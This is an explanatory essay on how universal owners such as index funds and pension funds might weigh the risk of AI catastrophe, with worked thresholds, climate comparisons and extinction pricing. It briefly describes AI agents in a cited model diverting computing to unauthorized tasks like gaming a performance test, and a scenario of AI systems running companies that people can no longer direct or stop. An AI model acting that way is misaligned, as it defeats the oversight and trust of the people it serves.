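# Diversified Shareholders and the Risk of AI Catastrophe

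## What is a universal owner, and why might one care about AI catastrophe?

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its holdings roughly mirror the whole economy. Big pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds, such as Norway's) come closest. Such an investor owns a piece of almost every listed company, so when one company damages the others, the investor loses money on the rest of its portfolio. Universal ownership theory holds that these investors therefore have a financial self-interest in restraining companies that harm the wider economy. The theory dates from the 1990s, and most of the work on it concerns climate change. A few writers have since applied it to artificial intelligence and to AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm from AI, from global economic collapse to human extinction.

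### Shares, votes and funds

A share is a small piece of ownership in a company. It entitles the holder to part of any profit the company pays out and, usually, to a vote at the annual meeting, where shareholders elect the directors who oversee management. Shareholders can also propose resolutions for a vote. In the United States these are mostly advisory, so the board usually doesn't have to act on one that passes.

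Most savers hold shares through institutions, which are either asset owners or asset managers. An asset owner, such as a pension fund, invests for its own beneficiaries. An asset manager, such as BlackRock, invests other people's money for a fee. Often both are involved in the same shares. For example, a pension fund may hire BlackRock to run its American holdings, and BlackRock then casts the votes unless the pension fund has arranged to cast them itself. The gains and losses go to the pension fund's members, not to BlackRock.

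Much of this money sits in index funds. An index fund holds every company in a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, in proportions set by the list. The fund cannot sell a company its managers dislike while that company stays on the list. The largest managers of index funds are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together called the Big Three. In September 2021 they managed about $22 trillion and cast roughly a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Law professor Madison Condon said in an interview with UVA Law (2021) that each holds a few percent of any single company, sometimes as much as ten. Condon traced part of their growth to a change in American retirement saving that began in the 1980s, when employers moved from guaranteed pensions to individual accounts. Workers invest these accounts at their own risk, largely through funds, and many people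 own part of Exxon this way without knowing it.

### One company or all of them

Investors spread their money across companies because some risks cancel out. A failed product or a lost lawsuit is a diversifiable risk: it hurts one company, but in a large portfolio the good luck of others makes up for it. Diversification can't remove systematic risk, such as the risk of a recession or a pandemic, which hits nearly all holdings together.

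If a portfolio has n holdings of equal size, each with variance σ² (a measure of how widely its return varies), and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the portfolio's variance is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding holdings shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. If each share has a standard deviation of 30% and the correlation is 0.25, a hundred holdings bring the portfolio's standard deviation down to about 15%, and ten thousand hardly lower it further.

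Standard portfolio theory takes the risk that diversification cannot remove as given. Universal ownership theory does not, because some of that risk comes from the conduct of companies the investor partly owns. In *When Fiduciaries Collide*, Paul Rissman, co-founder of the advocacy group Rights CoLab, distinguishes "systematic" risk, a portfolio's sensitivity to forces that move all assets, from "systemic" risk, meaning threats to the market itself, which investors might reduce.

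Companies add to such threats through externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who have no part in the decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) can release a new model three months early by cutting short its tests for misuse. The early release adds $10 billion to the developer's value, but criminals use the model for fraud and for breaking into computer systems, which costs other listed companies $30 billion and the public $20 billion. An investor who owns 1% of the developer and nothing else gains $100 million. An investor who owns 1% of every listed company gains the same $100 million but loses $300 million on its other holdings, so it would prefer that the developer wait. Economists would say that this second investor has internalized part of the externality, because it bears some of the damage and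 therefore takes it into account. It still has no financial reason to consider the public's $20 billion loss, except where households made poorer by the harm later buy less from companies in its portfolio.

*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) states that a diversified owner gains from curbing a harmful company when its share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit to the rest of its holdings. Suppose the owner holds a fraction s of the developer and a fraction t of every other company. If G is the developer's gain from the risky act and H is the harm to the other companies, the owner wants restraint when tH > sG. An index fund across the whole market has s equal to t, so it wants restraint whenever H exceeds G, regardless of the size of its stake. An owner of 0.1% of everything and an owner of 10% of everything therefore want the same decision, but the larger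 owner has more money at stake and so more reason to put effort into the matter. An owner with twice as large a stake in the developer as in everything else wants restraint only when the harm is more than twice the gain.

### From pension votes to portfolio primacy

The idea assumes that institutions use their votes, and for a long time they did not. In 1984 most American institutional investors routinely threw their ballots away or voted with management, according to Bebchuk and Davis's memoir *Bob Monks*. Robert Monks, who did most to change this, was then the new pension regulator at the US Department of Labor. That April he told a dinner of retirement-plan administrators that the vote attached to a share was an asset, and that they had to use it in the interest of savers. Bebchuk and Davis suspect he was bluffing, because he had a small staff and thin legal grounds. But in 1988 the department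 set out the duty formally in a letter to the cosmetics company Avon.

Urwin (2011), in *Pension Funds as Universal Owners*, credits Monks and Nell Minow with first using the term "universal owner" in 1996, the year they published *Watching the Watchers*. The economic argument came mainly from James Hawley and Andrew Williams. Early in the twentieth century, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had identified the central problem of the large corporation as the separation of ownership from control, since shareholders owned the company but did not run it. Hawley and Williams (1997), in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism*, observed that ownership had since become concentrated again in pension funds and mutual funds. By the 1990s such institutions held more than half the shares of the thousand largest American corporations. Their book *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000) argued that an institution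 that owns a cross-section of the economy has to consider how each company affects the others, and so acquires something close to a public interest in how the economy fares. Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, wrote that these owners' long-term interests overlap with those of the whole economy "to a large degree".

Roger Urwin, a pensions consultant, insists that the universal owner's motive is purely financial and that any benefit to society is a by-product. This matters legally because pension trustees have a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they look after. A trustee who restrains a polluter to protect members' savings has a stronger legal position than one who does so out of conviction. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* makes the same distinction between universal owners and ESG investors,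 who weigh environmental, social and governance factors. The article also classes the largest index funds as lesser universal owners, with a narrower range of holdings than the biggest pension and sovereign funds.

The theory conflicts with shareholder primacy, the older doctrine that directors should maximize the value of their own company's shares. One classic justification for that doctrine is that shareholders receive whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, so nobody has a better reason to want it run well. Condon objects that this reasoning fails once the shareholders also own the rest of the economy, because they may then prefer the company to earn less. The rival view, portfolio primacy, is that investors should steer companies to raise the value of the whole portfolio, even at one company's expense. Interest in this view has grown partly out of disappointment with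 the state. In *Controlling Externalities*, Dharmapala and Khanna point to a widespread claim that regulation and liability law do not make companies pay for the harm they cause, which leads scholars to look for another mechanism.

Work on universal owners has mostly concerned the climate. Urwin reproduces an estimate by the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network backed by the United Nations, that the 3,000 largest listed companies imposed $2.15 trillion of external costs in 2008. Greenhouse gases made up two-thirds of that, and water use, pollution, waste, fish and timber made up the rest. Condon considers a case in which BlackRock forces Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40% and each loses a fifth of its share price. BlackRock's stakes in the two companies fall by $6.3 billion. Using a standard model of climate and the economy, Condon added up the avoided damage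 over a century at a discount rate of 7% and found a saving of $9.7 billion across BlackRock's portfolio. Condon calls the exercise an oversimplification. It omits, for example, how supply and demand for oil would respond. Still, it could draw on decades of research linking a quantity of carbon to a loss of output. AI has no unit comparable to the tonne of carbon, and nobody can measure with any confidence how much a given AI release adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

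### Bearing the harm, wanting less of it, and being able to reduce it

Advocates of universal ownership often conflate three claims: that diversified owners bear the harm, that they want it reduced, and that they can reduce it. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

The most secure claim is that a universal owner bears some of the harm from externalities. Urwin lists three routes by which an externality reaches the owner: through shares in the company that caused it, through other holdings, and through social costs that reach the owner as taxes or a weaker economy. How much of the total harm the owner bears depends on what kind of harm AI does and to whom.

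It is harder to establish that universal owners want to prevent such losses. An owner that bears a loss may still come out ahead if the developer's gains are larger. It may also expect other investors to do the work, since every shareholder in the market benefits whether or not it helped. Urwin found in 2011 that few funds had adopted the philosophy, and blamed short-term targets, career worries, and a financial case that owners found hard to express and validate. Urwin also thought the idea applied to asset managers only indirectly. Condon told UVA Law that the Big Three asset managers never explicitly justify pressure on an oil company by its effect on their other holdings, so scholars have to infer that motive from their votes.

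One such inference concerns a 2021 vote at Exxon, in which Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of the company, won three board seats with the Big Three's support. Condon cited an analysis by Edward Rock and Marcel Kahan, of New York University, which found that investors with more Exxon in their portfolios than the market average were much less likely to back the challenge. The condition tH > sG predicts this pattern. But investors who choose to hold extra Exxon probably also think well of its management, which alone could explain their votes.

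A shareholder with a few percent of the votes cannot control a company, and directors have duties of their own. In Rissman's example, a pension trustee asks a board to reduce its company's externalities because they endanger the whole retirement fund. The board refuses because the change would lower the long-term value of the company's own shares. Both are fulfilling their legal duties. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder's suit against Meta's directors, a Delaware court held that directors owe their duty to the long-term value of the company's shares, not to any particular shareholder's wider interests. The trustee can campaign to vote the directors out, but Rissman doubts how well such campaigns work, since a board may decline the resignation of a director who fails to win a majority.

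### Who has applied the theory to AI

The most systematic extension of universal ownership to extreme risks is *Financing Our Final Hour*, by Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024). They consider catastrophes ranging from the death of 10–25% of the world's population to extinction, and ask which reasons for investors to act on fossil fuels also apply to nuclear war, engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and advanced AI. A search of some 15,000 papers on catastrophic risk for work on corporate governance or business ethics found only one relevant piece, which did not deal with catastrophic risk directly. They write that universal ownership was an old idea, but that using it as a reason to invest with such catastrophes in mind was new.

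Kemp and colleagues' endorsement is mixed. They find "strong theoretical grounds" for universal owners to steer money away from global risks. A few pages later, however, they call the case for protecting broad economic stability through investment "even more unclear" than the case from profit or legal risk, because hardly anyone had argued for it in public. They also rate investors' leverage over each hazard, by judgement rather than measurement, giving "medium" to advanced AI and nuclear war and "high" to climate change. They found no investor campaign on advanced AI, although a survey they cite found that 39 of 72 projects to build human-level AI were inside companies.

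Alex Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, makes a much bolder case in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?*, an essay for Project Syndicate. Friedman asks who could act on the warning in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Friedman argues that extra risk can be rational for a technology company if it brings a competitive advantage, and for a state if it shifts the balance of power, but not for institutions that own a bit of everything, because for them "a calamitous failure anywhere leads to loss everywhere". Friedman therefore wants large asset owners to form a compact. Members would give companies access to their capital only if the companies met defined AI oversight standards, such as independent safety audits, and would bind their asset managers to the same terms. A neutral nonprofit would pool the data and publish benchmarks.

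Friedman's essay is a fair statement of the first claim, but it moves to the third rather quickly. Friedman puts the assets of sovereign funds, public pensions and large endowments at more than $75 trillion, about 70% of world GDP, and describes these institutions as owners of a majority of the world economy. But GDP measures a year's output, not the stock of assets people own, so the ratio cannot show that these institutions own a majority. The historical precedents are also uneven. Friedman cites the Sullivan Principles, a code that investors used to press American companies in apartheid South Africa on labour and civil rights, but acknowledges that Leon Sullivan renounced them after ten years and called for a full boycott.

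Kemp and colleagues describe a further limit on the threat to withhold capital. Investors have most influence when a company is raising new money. When they sell existing shares on the stock market, the shares pass to another holder and the company loses no cash. A developer that can fund itself from revenue, or from investors outside the compact, has little to fear from the members' refusal to invest, however much those members stand to lose from what it does.

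## How much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would a diversified portfolio bear?

The share of the harm depends on what the catastrophe destroys. A worldwide economic collapse could wipe out most of the value of a diversified portfolio, and shareholders might then bear something like a third of the total loss. Human extinction would wipe out the whole portfolio, but stocks would make up only about 2% of the total loss if one values American lives at the figure US regulators use. An investor who considers only money therefore has some reason to want restraint from AI developers in both cases, but far too little in the case of extinction.

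### A rule for risky steps

The condition tH > sG, by which an owner weighs harm to its other holdings against one company's gain, assumes that the harm is certain. With a catastrophe, the owner weighs a fairly sure gain against a small added chance of an enormous loss. Suppose a frontier developer could release a model with weak safeguards, which would add G to the developer's value and q to the probability of a catastrophe that costs society L. Let V be the developer's market value, and M the part of L that falls on all listed companies, including the developer.

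Someone who owns shares only in the developer can lose at most the value of those shares, because shareholders are not liable for a company's debts. If they own 1% of the company, they gain 1% of G from the release and expect to lose 1% of qV, so they should object when q exceeds G/V. A universal owner with 1% of every listed company also gains 1% of G but expects to lose 1% of qM, so it should object when q exceeds G/M. As in the certain case, the size of the stake cancels out. Society should object when q exceeds G/L, assuming the developer's gain is also a gain to society, which is often not true.

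In the following example, with invented figures, G is $50 billion.

| Who decides | What they could lose | They object if the release adds more than |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of the developer alone | $1 trillion | 5% |
| Universal owners | $30 trillion | about 0.17% |
| Society | $100 trillion | 0.05% |

Diversification makes the universal owner 30 times stricter than the developer's other shareholders, but the owner would still accept more than three times the risk that society should. If a release added 0.1 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe and earned the developer $50 billion, the expected loss would be $30 billion for listed companies and $100 billion for society. A universal owner should approve it. If developers made twenty such releases, the owner should approve each one, and together they would add about 2 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.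 Society's expected loss would be $2 trillion, against $1 trillion in gains.

Shareholders of a small developer have hardly any reason for caution, because they have little to lose compared with the damage the company might do. If the company is worth $60 billion and stands to gain $50 billion, their threshold is 83%.

The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $30 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $300 billion. A pension fund that has promised fixed benefits would probably consider the 1% chance worse, and so apply a stricter threshold. A bigger problem is that nobody knows q. Investors can't tell whether a given release adds 0.03% or 0.3% to the chance of a catastrophe, so the thresholds would be of little use at a shareholder vote. They are more useful for showing how incomplete the owner's incentive is, since the owner counts only a fraction M/L of the harm, here 30%.

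The rule also assumes that owners think they can change q, and most investors have no reason to think so. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, models an economy in which companies hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it to tasks nobody authorized, such as gaming a performance test. The more they divert across the economy, the more likely it is that a loss destroys part of everyone's output. Each investor allows for this loss when deciding what AI capacity is worth, but takes the probability of the loss as given because one investor has a negligible effect on it. Together, investors can therefore build too much AI capacity, in which case a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

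An investor who owned every company would have a reason to coordinate that cut. But the investor would count only lost profits, and in the model workers lose the same fraction of their income as owners do. The investor might also cut in the wrong industry. When Pinter adds a second industry to the model, expanding AI capacity in one can raise the price of the other's products, which draws the other industry's AI agents back to useful work and reduces diversion overall. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply that agents divert relatively little and that the common risk adds little to this diversion for now. Asking AI models is a weak way to measure these values, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

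### What the climate estimates imply

No one seems to have estimated M/L for an AI catastrophe. The nearest evidence comes from work on climate change, where economists at least have models of the damage.

Condon's BlackRock calculation applies the rule to a case where the harm is certain. Condon weighs a loss of $6.3 billion on Exxon and Chevron against $9.7 billion of avoided damage. To get the second figure, Condon ran William Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the world economy twice, once with emissions on their usual path and once after removing 1% of industrial emissions each year until 2100, and took the difference in damage. Condon then assumed that climate damage reduces a diversified investor's cash flows in proportion to the damage to the economy. Since 6.3 is 65% of 9.7, BlackRock gains only if its funds bear at least 65% of the damage that this assumption assigns to them.

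There is some reason to think that diversified portfolios would bear less than a proportionate share of the harm. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) examined BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds, which held $1.4 trillion between them. The companies in these funds earn 8% of their revenue in India, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, which have 15% of world GDP and 52% of the world's people. Tallarita used the economist Richard Tol's estimates of how much climate damage each country will suffer to compare BlackRock's funds with a hypothetical fund whose revenues match each country's share of world GDP. BlackRock's funds bore less than half as much of the damage as the hypothetical fund.

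This result only compares one fund with another, and doesn't show that index funds bear nearly half of all climate damage. For simplicity, Tallarita assumed that companies bear the entire social cost of climate change in each country where they operate, in proportion to their local revenue. This assumption is generous, and Tallarita expects the true share to be smaller because much of the damage in poor countries will be deaths and ill health.

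The estimate also depends heavily on Tol's figures, in which the United States bears 0.6% of the worldwide cost and Africa bears 30.4%. Nordhaus, whom Tallarita also cites, put the US share at 15% and Africa's at 3%. With Nordhaus's figures, the shortfall for BlackRock's funds would be smaller.

If one nevertheless halves Condon's $9.7 billion, the saving is less than $4.9 billion, and BlackRock should not intervene at Exxon and Chevron. This is a rough check, since the two calculations use different models and different sets of holdings. But modest changes in how much of the damage a universal owner bears can clearly remove its reason to act on climate change.

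The geographical shortfall may not apply to AI. Rich countries depend more on computer networks, so an attack by AI systems on banks and power grids might harm the companies in an index fund more than it would harm subsistence farmers. But the poor might again do worse in an engineered pandemic.

Discounting is less of a problem for AI than for the climate. Tallarita notes that most experts would discount climate damage at 1% to 3% a year, whereas the stock market discounts future profits at 7% or more. In Tallarita's example, a fund that owns 1% of the economy would pay roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100 if it discounted at 2% or 3%, but no more than $55 million at 7%. But a dollar lost only ten years from now is worth 82 cents today at 2% and 51 cents at 7%. If AI catastrophe is a risk of the next decade or two, discounting at the market's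 rate somewhat reduces the weight investors give the loss but does not eliminate it.

### What a portfolio omits

In 2019, listed companies contributed slightly more than a quarter of US GDP and employed less than 30% of private-sector workers outside farming, according to a study by Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz that Tallarita cites. The rest of the economy consists of family firms, partnerships, farms, public services and companies that have not sold shares to the public, none of which an index fund owns. Large pension and sovereign funds do own some unlisted companies, along with bonds and buildings, so a collapse would cost them more than the fall in their listed shares.

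Even within listed companies, much of the output goes to employees. If a collapse closed a supermarket chain, its shareholders would lose the profits, but its staff would lose their wages, which are usually many times larger. The 30% in the invented example therefore probably overstates the share of the harm that universal owners would bear, at least in a collapse that hits all parts of the economy equally.

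People who own no shares affect a portfolio's value mainly as customers and workers. This influences both the kind and the amount of protection an owner would ask for. Tallarita's climate example is a company that moves its offices away from the coast, which protects its shareholders but not the people who still live there. An AI developer could do something similar if it found that its model could break into a common type of computer system. It could warn its few hundred largest corporate customers and help them repair their systems, while hospitals, small firms and households remained exposed. That would prevent most of the loss to an index fund at low cost, so a universal owner with purely financial motives would have little reason to demand more.

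Large companies can generally afford such defences better than small ones. Tallarita tested how much this matters with a hypothetical cut in emissions that costs oil companies $1 trillion and benefits all other companies by a total of $1.2 trillion. When the benefits were proportional to company size, broad index funds gained. When Tallarita instead assumed that large companies benefit proportionally less, most of the big index funds in the simulation lost money even though companies as a whole gained, because the funds invest mostly in very large companies.

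Future generations count for even less in the value of a portfolio. A share price includes profits far into the future, but at a discount rate of 7%, a dollar of profit fifty years from now adds only about three cents to it. The price also leaves out the value of future people's lives to themselves. If the main tragedy of extinction is the loss of everyone who might have lived, as some people think, then a portfolio's value reflects almost none of it.

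### Lives and shares

The largest omission is the value that living people place on staying alive. When US government agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value a life at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000), but it buys protection for decades of remaining life, and people could pay it over many years. The total for 340 million Americans is $34 trillion.

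A 1% chance of losing the stock market is a much smaller expected loss. Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* reports that 218 companies worth $42.4 trillion made up 62% of the index in July 2026, so the whole index was worth about $68 trillion. A 1% chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of $0.68 trillion, one-fiftieth of $34 trillion. The full American stock market is somewhat larger than the S&P 500, but the difference hardly changes the comparison.

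The $100 trillion social loss in the invented example might be about right for a severe economic collapse, but it is far too low for extinction. American lives alone would be valued at $3,400 trillion. Under the decision rule, if a step earns a developer $50 billion, an investor who counts only the S&P 500 should object once it adds more than about 0.07 percentage points to the probability of extinction. Americans who count American lives should object at 0.0015 percentage points.

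The Covid-19 pandemic shows that share prices can rise even when many people die. Jones puts American deaths at 1.3 million. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths amount to a loss of $13 trillion, though the figure is lower if one accounts for most victims being old. The S&P 500 ended 2020 about 16% higher than it began. Government support and the success of technology companies contributed a lot to that rise, and a worse pandemic would presumably have hurt share prices more. Still, a diversified investor who looked only at the portfolio's value in those months would have missed most of the harm.

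Jones then asks how much society should spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. In the model, a single decision-maker divides income between consumption and safety, and extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of ten years. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across ten million runs with randomly chosen assumptions, the average is 8.1%, though in a third of the runs it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

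These percentages look too high given Jones's own inputs. Jones values removing the avoidable half of the risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158%. The model appears to count the cost of ten years of spending as if it were one. With all ten years counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case averts only about 40 cents' worth of risk, and the best policy is to spend nothing unless spending reduces risk more effectively than Jones assumes. The figure of $100,000 per person does not depend on this part of the model, so the comparison between lives and shares is unaffected.

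For any spending to be worthwhile in Jones's model, the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the value of the avoidable risk must exceed one. In the baseline case, the product is three. For an investor who counts the value of shares instead of the value of lives, it is about fifty times smaller, or 0.06. So even by Jones's accounting, which favours spending, this investor would not pay for safety work that benefits everyone. It might still object to a particular reckless step, since refusing one step can cost much less than making AI safe in general.

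### Beneficiaries who want to live

An obvious reply is that this investor doesn't exist, because pension funds invest for people who care about more than their pensions. For a fund with a million members and $300 billion in assets, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $3 billion. At $10 million per life, the expected loss to its members is $100 billion. A fund that served all its members' interests would therefore weigh the risk more than thirty times as heavily as one that served only their financial interests in the fund. The same reasoning applies to wages, since most members who haven't retired have a job to lose.

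In theory this is a good reply. Tallarita cites a supporting argument from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who wrote in 2017 that companies should maximize their shareholders' welfare rather than the market value of their shares. If shareholders would give up some profit to avoid pollution, the company should let them. A risk to the shareholders' own lives seems as strong a case for this view as any.

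The law gives fund managers less discretion. Under US law, as Tallarita explains, a mutual fund's managers must act on behalf of that fund's investors, and courts and regulators usually take this to mean their interests as investors. The federal statute on private pensions requires trustees to act for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits, such as retirement income. A trustee who gave up returns to keep members alive, and said so, would risk a lawsuit.

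This may matter less than it seems, because protecting survival also protects returns. A trustee who opposes a step that adds 1% to the risk of extinction can truthfully say that it threatens the whole portfolio. The conflict arises only for smaller risks, between 0.0015% and 0.07% in the example above, where members would want the trustee to object but the expected loss to the portfolio would not justify it. Even then the trustee might be able to object safely, since, as Condon observes, institutions' true motives may go undetected and unpunished if they can offer a plausible business reason for how they vote. Such reasons are easy to find with AI, because a developer that cuts corners on safety also risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers.

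Members may also disagree about AI. In an earlier paper, Jones (2024) found that people could reasonably accept quite large extinction risks from AI if it also reduces mortality, for example by curing diseases. A 75-year-old with cancer might want developers to hurry, while a healthy 25-year-old might want them to wait. A trustee who claims to act on members' wish to live would have to find out what they want or guess.

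### The gains from AI

The analysis so far includes only the universal owner's share of the developer's gain. In practice, a more capable model also benefits companies that sell chips, electricity and data centres, and companies that use AI to cut their costs. An index fund holds shares in all of these companies, and they now make up a very large part of it.

AI companies' share of the S&P 500 depends on which companies one counts. The seven technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven made up about 35% of the index in May 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026). Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, used J.P. Morgan's wider list of 41 companies, which includes some utilities and equipment makers. Their share was 48.68% in October 2026. The 62% in Compare the Cloud's article covers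 every company for which AI is material to the business, a rather loose criterion that almost any large company could now meet. About half seems a reasonable estimate.

These spillovers increase the risk that a universal owner will accept. In the first example, listed companies stand to lose $30 trillion and society $100 trillion. If the release adds $400 billion to the value of listed companies as a group, instead of $50 billion to the developer alone, the owner's threshold rises from about 0.17% to 1.3%.

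Whether society should also accept more risk depends on where the $400 billion comes from. If $300 billion of it is wages that companies no longer pay, that money has moved from workers to shareholders. Society is only $100 billion better off, so its threshold is 0.1%. The universal owner now accepts thirteen times as much risk as society should, up from about three times in the original example.

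The universal owner can also be too cautious if competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, so that most of the gain goes to the public rather than shareholders. Suppose the release adds $50 billion to the developer's value, nothing to other companies, and $200 billion in lower prices and better services to consumers. Society gains $250 billion and should accept a risk of up to 0.25%, while the universal owner would object above 0.17%. I expect this to be rare for an extinction risk, because L is then so large compared with M that consumers would have to gain about fifty times as much as shareholders.

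*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models why workers could only partly protect themselves by owning shares in the companies that replace them. In the model, households can buy listed AI stocks, but founders and early investors hold much of the remaining AI equity in forms the public cannot trade, such as shares in companies that have not yet listed. When AI takes over more of the economy, income moves from households to these owners, and the households' shares make up for only some of the loss.

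Private ownership of an AI developer can bring an index fund's risk threshold closer to society's. The fund owns no part of an unlisted developer, except through listed companies that have a stake in it. If the fund's effective stake in the developer is half its stake in everything else, it receives half as much of the gain but bears the same loss. Its threshold in the original example then falls from about 0.17% to 0.08%, close to society's 0.05%. Funds that specialize in technology have a larger stake in developers than in everything else, so they should tolerate more risk.

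AI's weight in the index matters most when the proposal is to slow down the whole industry. If a slowdown cut the value of Bianco's 41 companies by 10% and left other companies unaffected, the S&P 500 would fall by 4.9%, or about $3.3 trillion. For an investor who counts only shares, this is worthwhile if the slowdown removes at least 4.9 percentage points of extinction risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the entire risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so the slowdown would have to eliminate nearly all of the risk or about half of it. For someone who values American lives at $10 million each, removing a tenth of a percentage point would justify the same $3.3 trillion loss.

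## Can the risk of human extinction be diversified, hedged or priced?

Investors cannot diversify the risk of human extinction, because extinction would end every company at once. They cannot hedge it either, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. They can price it, since a share is worth less if its dividends might stop. However, the effect on prices is modest and looks much like the effect of other beliefs about AI. A lower price also doesn't stop anyone from taking the risk, so prevention is the only protection left for an owner of the whole market.

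### Four outcomes

Besides diversifying a risk, investors can hedge it by buying something that pays out when the bad event happens, such as fire insurance. They price a risk when they pay less for an asset because of it. Even when investors cannot diversify away a risk, such as a recession, they may be able to hedge it, for instance with government bonds.

| Outcome | Does the risk shrink across many holdings? | Does any asset pay out? | Does it lower prices today? |
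|---|---|---|---|
| One company fails | Yes | Yes, such as an option on its shares | Yes, but only that company's |
| The stock market crashes | Hardly | Yes, such as an option on the index | Shares fall relative to safe bonds |
| A catastrophe with survivors | No | Perhaps, if whoever owes the money can still pay | Shares fall further relative to safe bonds |
| Extinction | No | No | Yes, all of them, by about the expected loss |

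If an AI developer goes bankrupt, an investor with equal stakes in 500 companies, including the developer, loses 0.2% of the portfolio and may get some of it back if customers move to a rival. An index fund could lose more, because the Magnificent Seven technology companies each make up about 5% of the S&P 500 on average. Investors can also buy a put option, which gives them the right to sell shares at an agreed price however far they have fallen.

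Put options on the whole index offer similar protection against a crash. However, the seller of each option loses what the buyer gains, so investors as a whole can't hedge against a crash, even though a single pension fund can. This especially limits hedging for universal owners, because they probably own shares in the banks and insurers that would have to pay them.

In a catastrophe with survivors, such as an engineered pandemic that halves world output, the value of a hedge depends on the institution that has to pay out. An insurer that owes more than it owns will not pay in full, and a government might repay its bonds in money that buys very little.

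Insurance against human extinction can't work because no one would be left to pay a claim or collect on it. An investor could still bet that other people will become more afraid of extinction, for example by selling long-term bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The bet makes money if fear spreads and bond prices fall, but the investor has to collect and spend the profit before extinction happens. The closest thing to a hedge against extinction itself is to spend one's savings sooner.

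### Companies that outlast human control

Both people and companies would survive some catastrophes. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023) asks whether existential catastrophes might include mass unemployment from automation, or the concentration of economic and political power. In a more extreme case, AI systems run the companies and people can no longer direct or stop them, while the factories and data centres keep working.

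What happens to a portfolio then depends on whether property rights survive. If the companies kept paying dividends to human shareholders, a diversified owner might become very rich while losing all influence over what the companies do. If the companies put all their profits into more computing capacity and never paid another dividend, the shares would be worthless to their owners, though their recorded market value could keep rising if AI systems traded the shares among themselves.

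Diversification does not help, since the same event cuts off the income from every company. A hedge could work in principle, because people would still need money. Anything that kept paying them, such as farmland whose owner could still enforce the title, would be extremely valuable. The effect on today's prices is therefore closer to that of a catastrophe with survivors than to that of extinction, although the outcome might be as permanent as extinction.

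### The extinction discount

Suppose a share is about to pay dividends at a rate of D dollars a year, the dividend grows at a yearly rate g, and investors require a yearly return r. Without any risk of extinction, the share is worth D/(r − g). If D is $4, r is 7% and g is 3%, the price is $100.

If humanity faces a single, immediate chance p of dying out, the share's owner receives nothing with probability p and the same dividends as before with probability 1 − p. This multiplies the price by 1 − p, so a 1% chance of extinction lowers it from $100 to $99. The same is true of bonds, buildings and every other asset. If the danger is ten years away, owners first collect ten years of dividends, which in this example make up a third of the share's value. A 1% chance then lowers the price by only about 0.7%.

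Extinction might instead be possible every year, with a constant yearly chance d. The probability that humanity survives for t years is then e^(−dt). A dividend paid t years from now is worth De^(gt) × e^(−rt) today if it is certain to arrive, and De^(−(r − g + d)t) once one multiplies by the chance of survival. Adding up all future dividends gives

price = D/(r − g + d).

The yearly risk, d, works like an increase in the discount rate. With r − g at 4% and d at 1%, the price falls by 20%, from $100 to $80. This is much more than a single 1% chance of extinction would cause, because the risk recurs every year and adds up to a 39% probability of extinction over fifty years. If the risk ended after twenty years, the price would fall by about 13%.

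The discount is larger for assets whose income lies far in the future. A payment due next year loses 1% of its value, and one due in thirty years loses 26%. A company whose r − g is 2%, because investors expect its profits to grow quickly, loses a third of its value. AI companies probably belong in this group, so fear of extinction should lower their share prices more than a water utility's. This is because their profits are more distant, and the discount would be the same for an equally fast-growing company with no connection to AI.

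### Why survivable disasters matter more to prices

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. How much more depends on risk aversion, which economists often write as γ. If people's consumption is multiplied by x, the value of an extra dollar to them is multiplied by x^(−γ). For example, if γ is 3 and consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes 2³ = 8 times as valuable.

This greatly affects what investors pay. For example, a safe bond might pay $100 next year whatever happens, while a share pays $100 in normal times and $50 in a disaster. The example ignores interest and assumes that a disaster would halve everyone's consumption.

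| Risk next year | Price of the bond | Price of the share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| 1% chance of a disaster with survivors | $107 | $103 |
| 1% chance of extinction | $99 | $99 |

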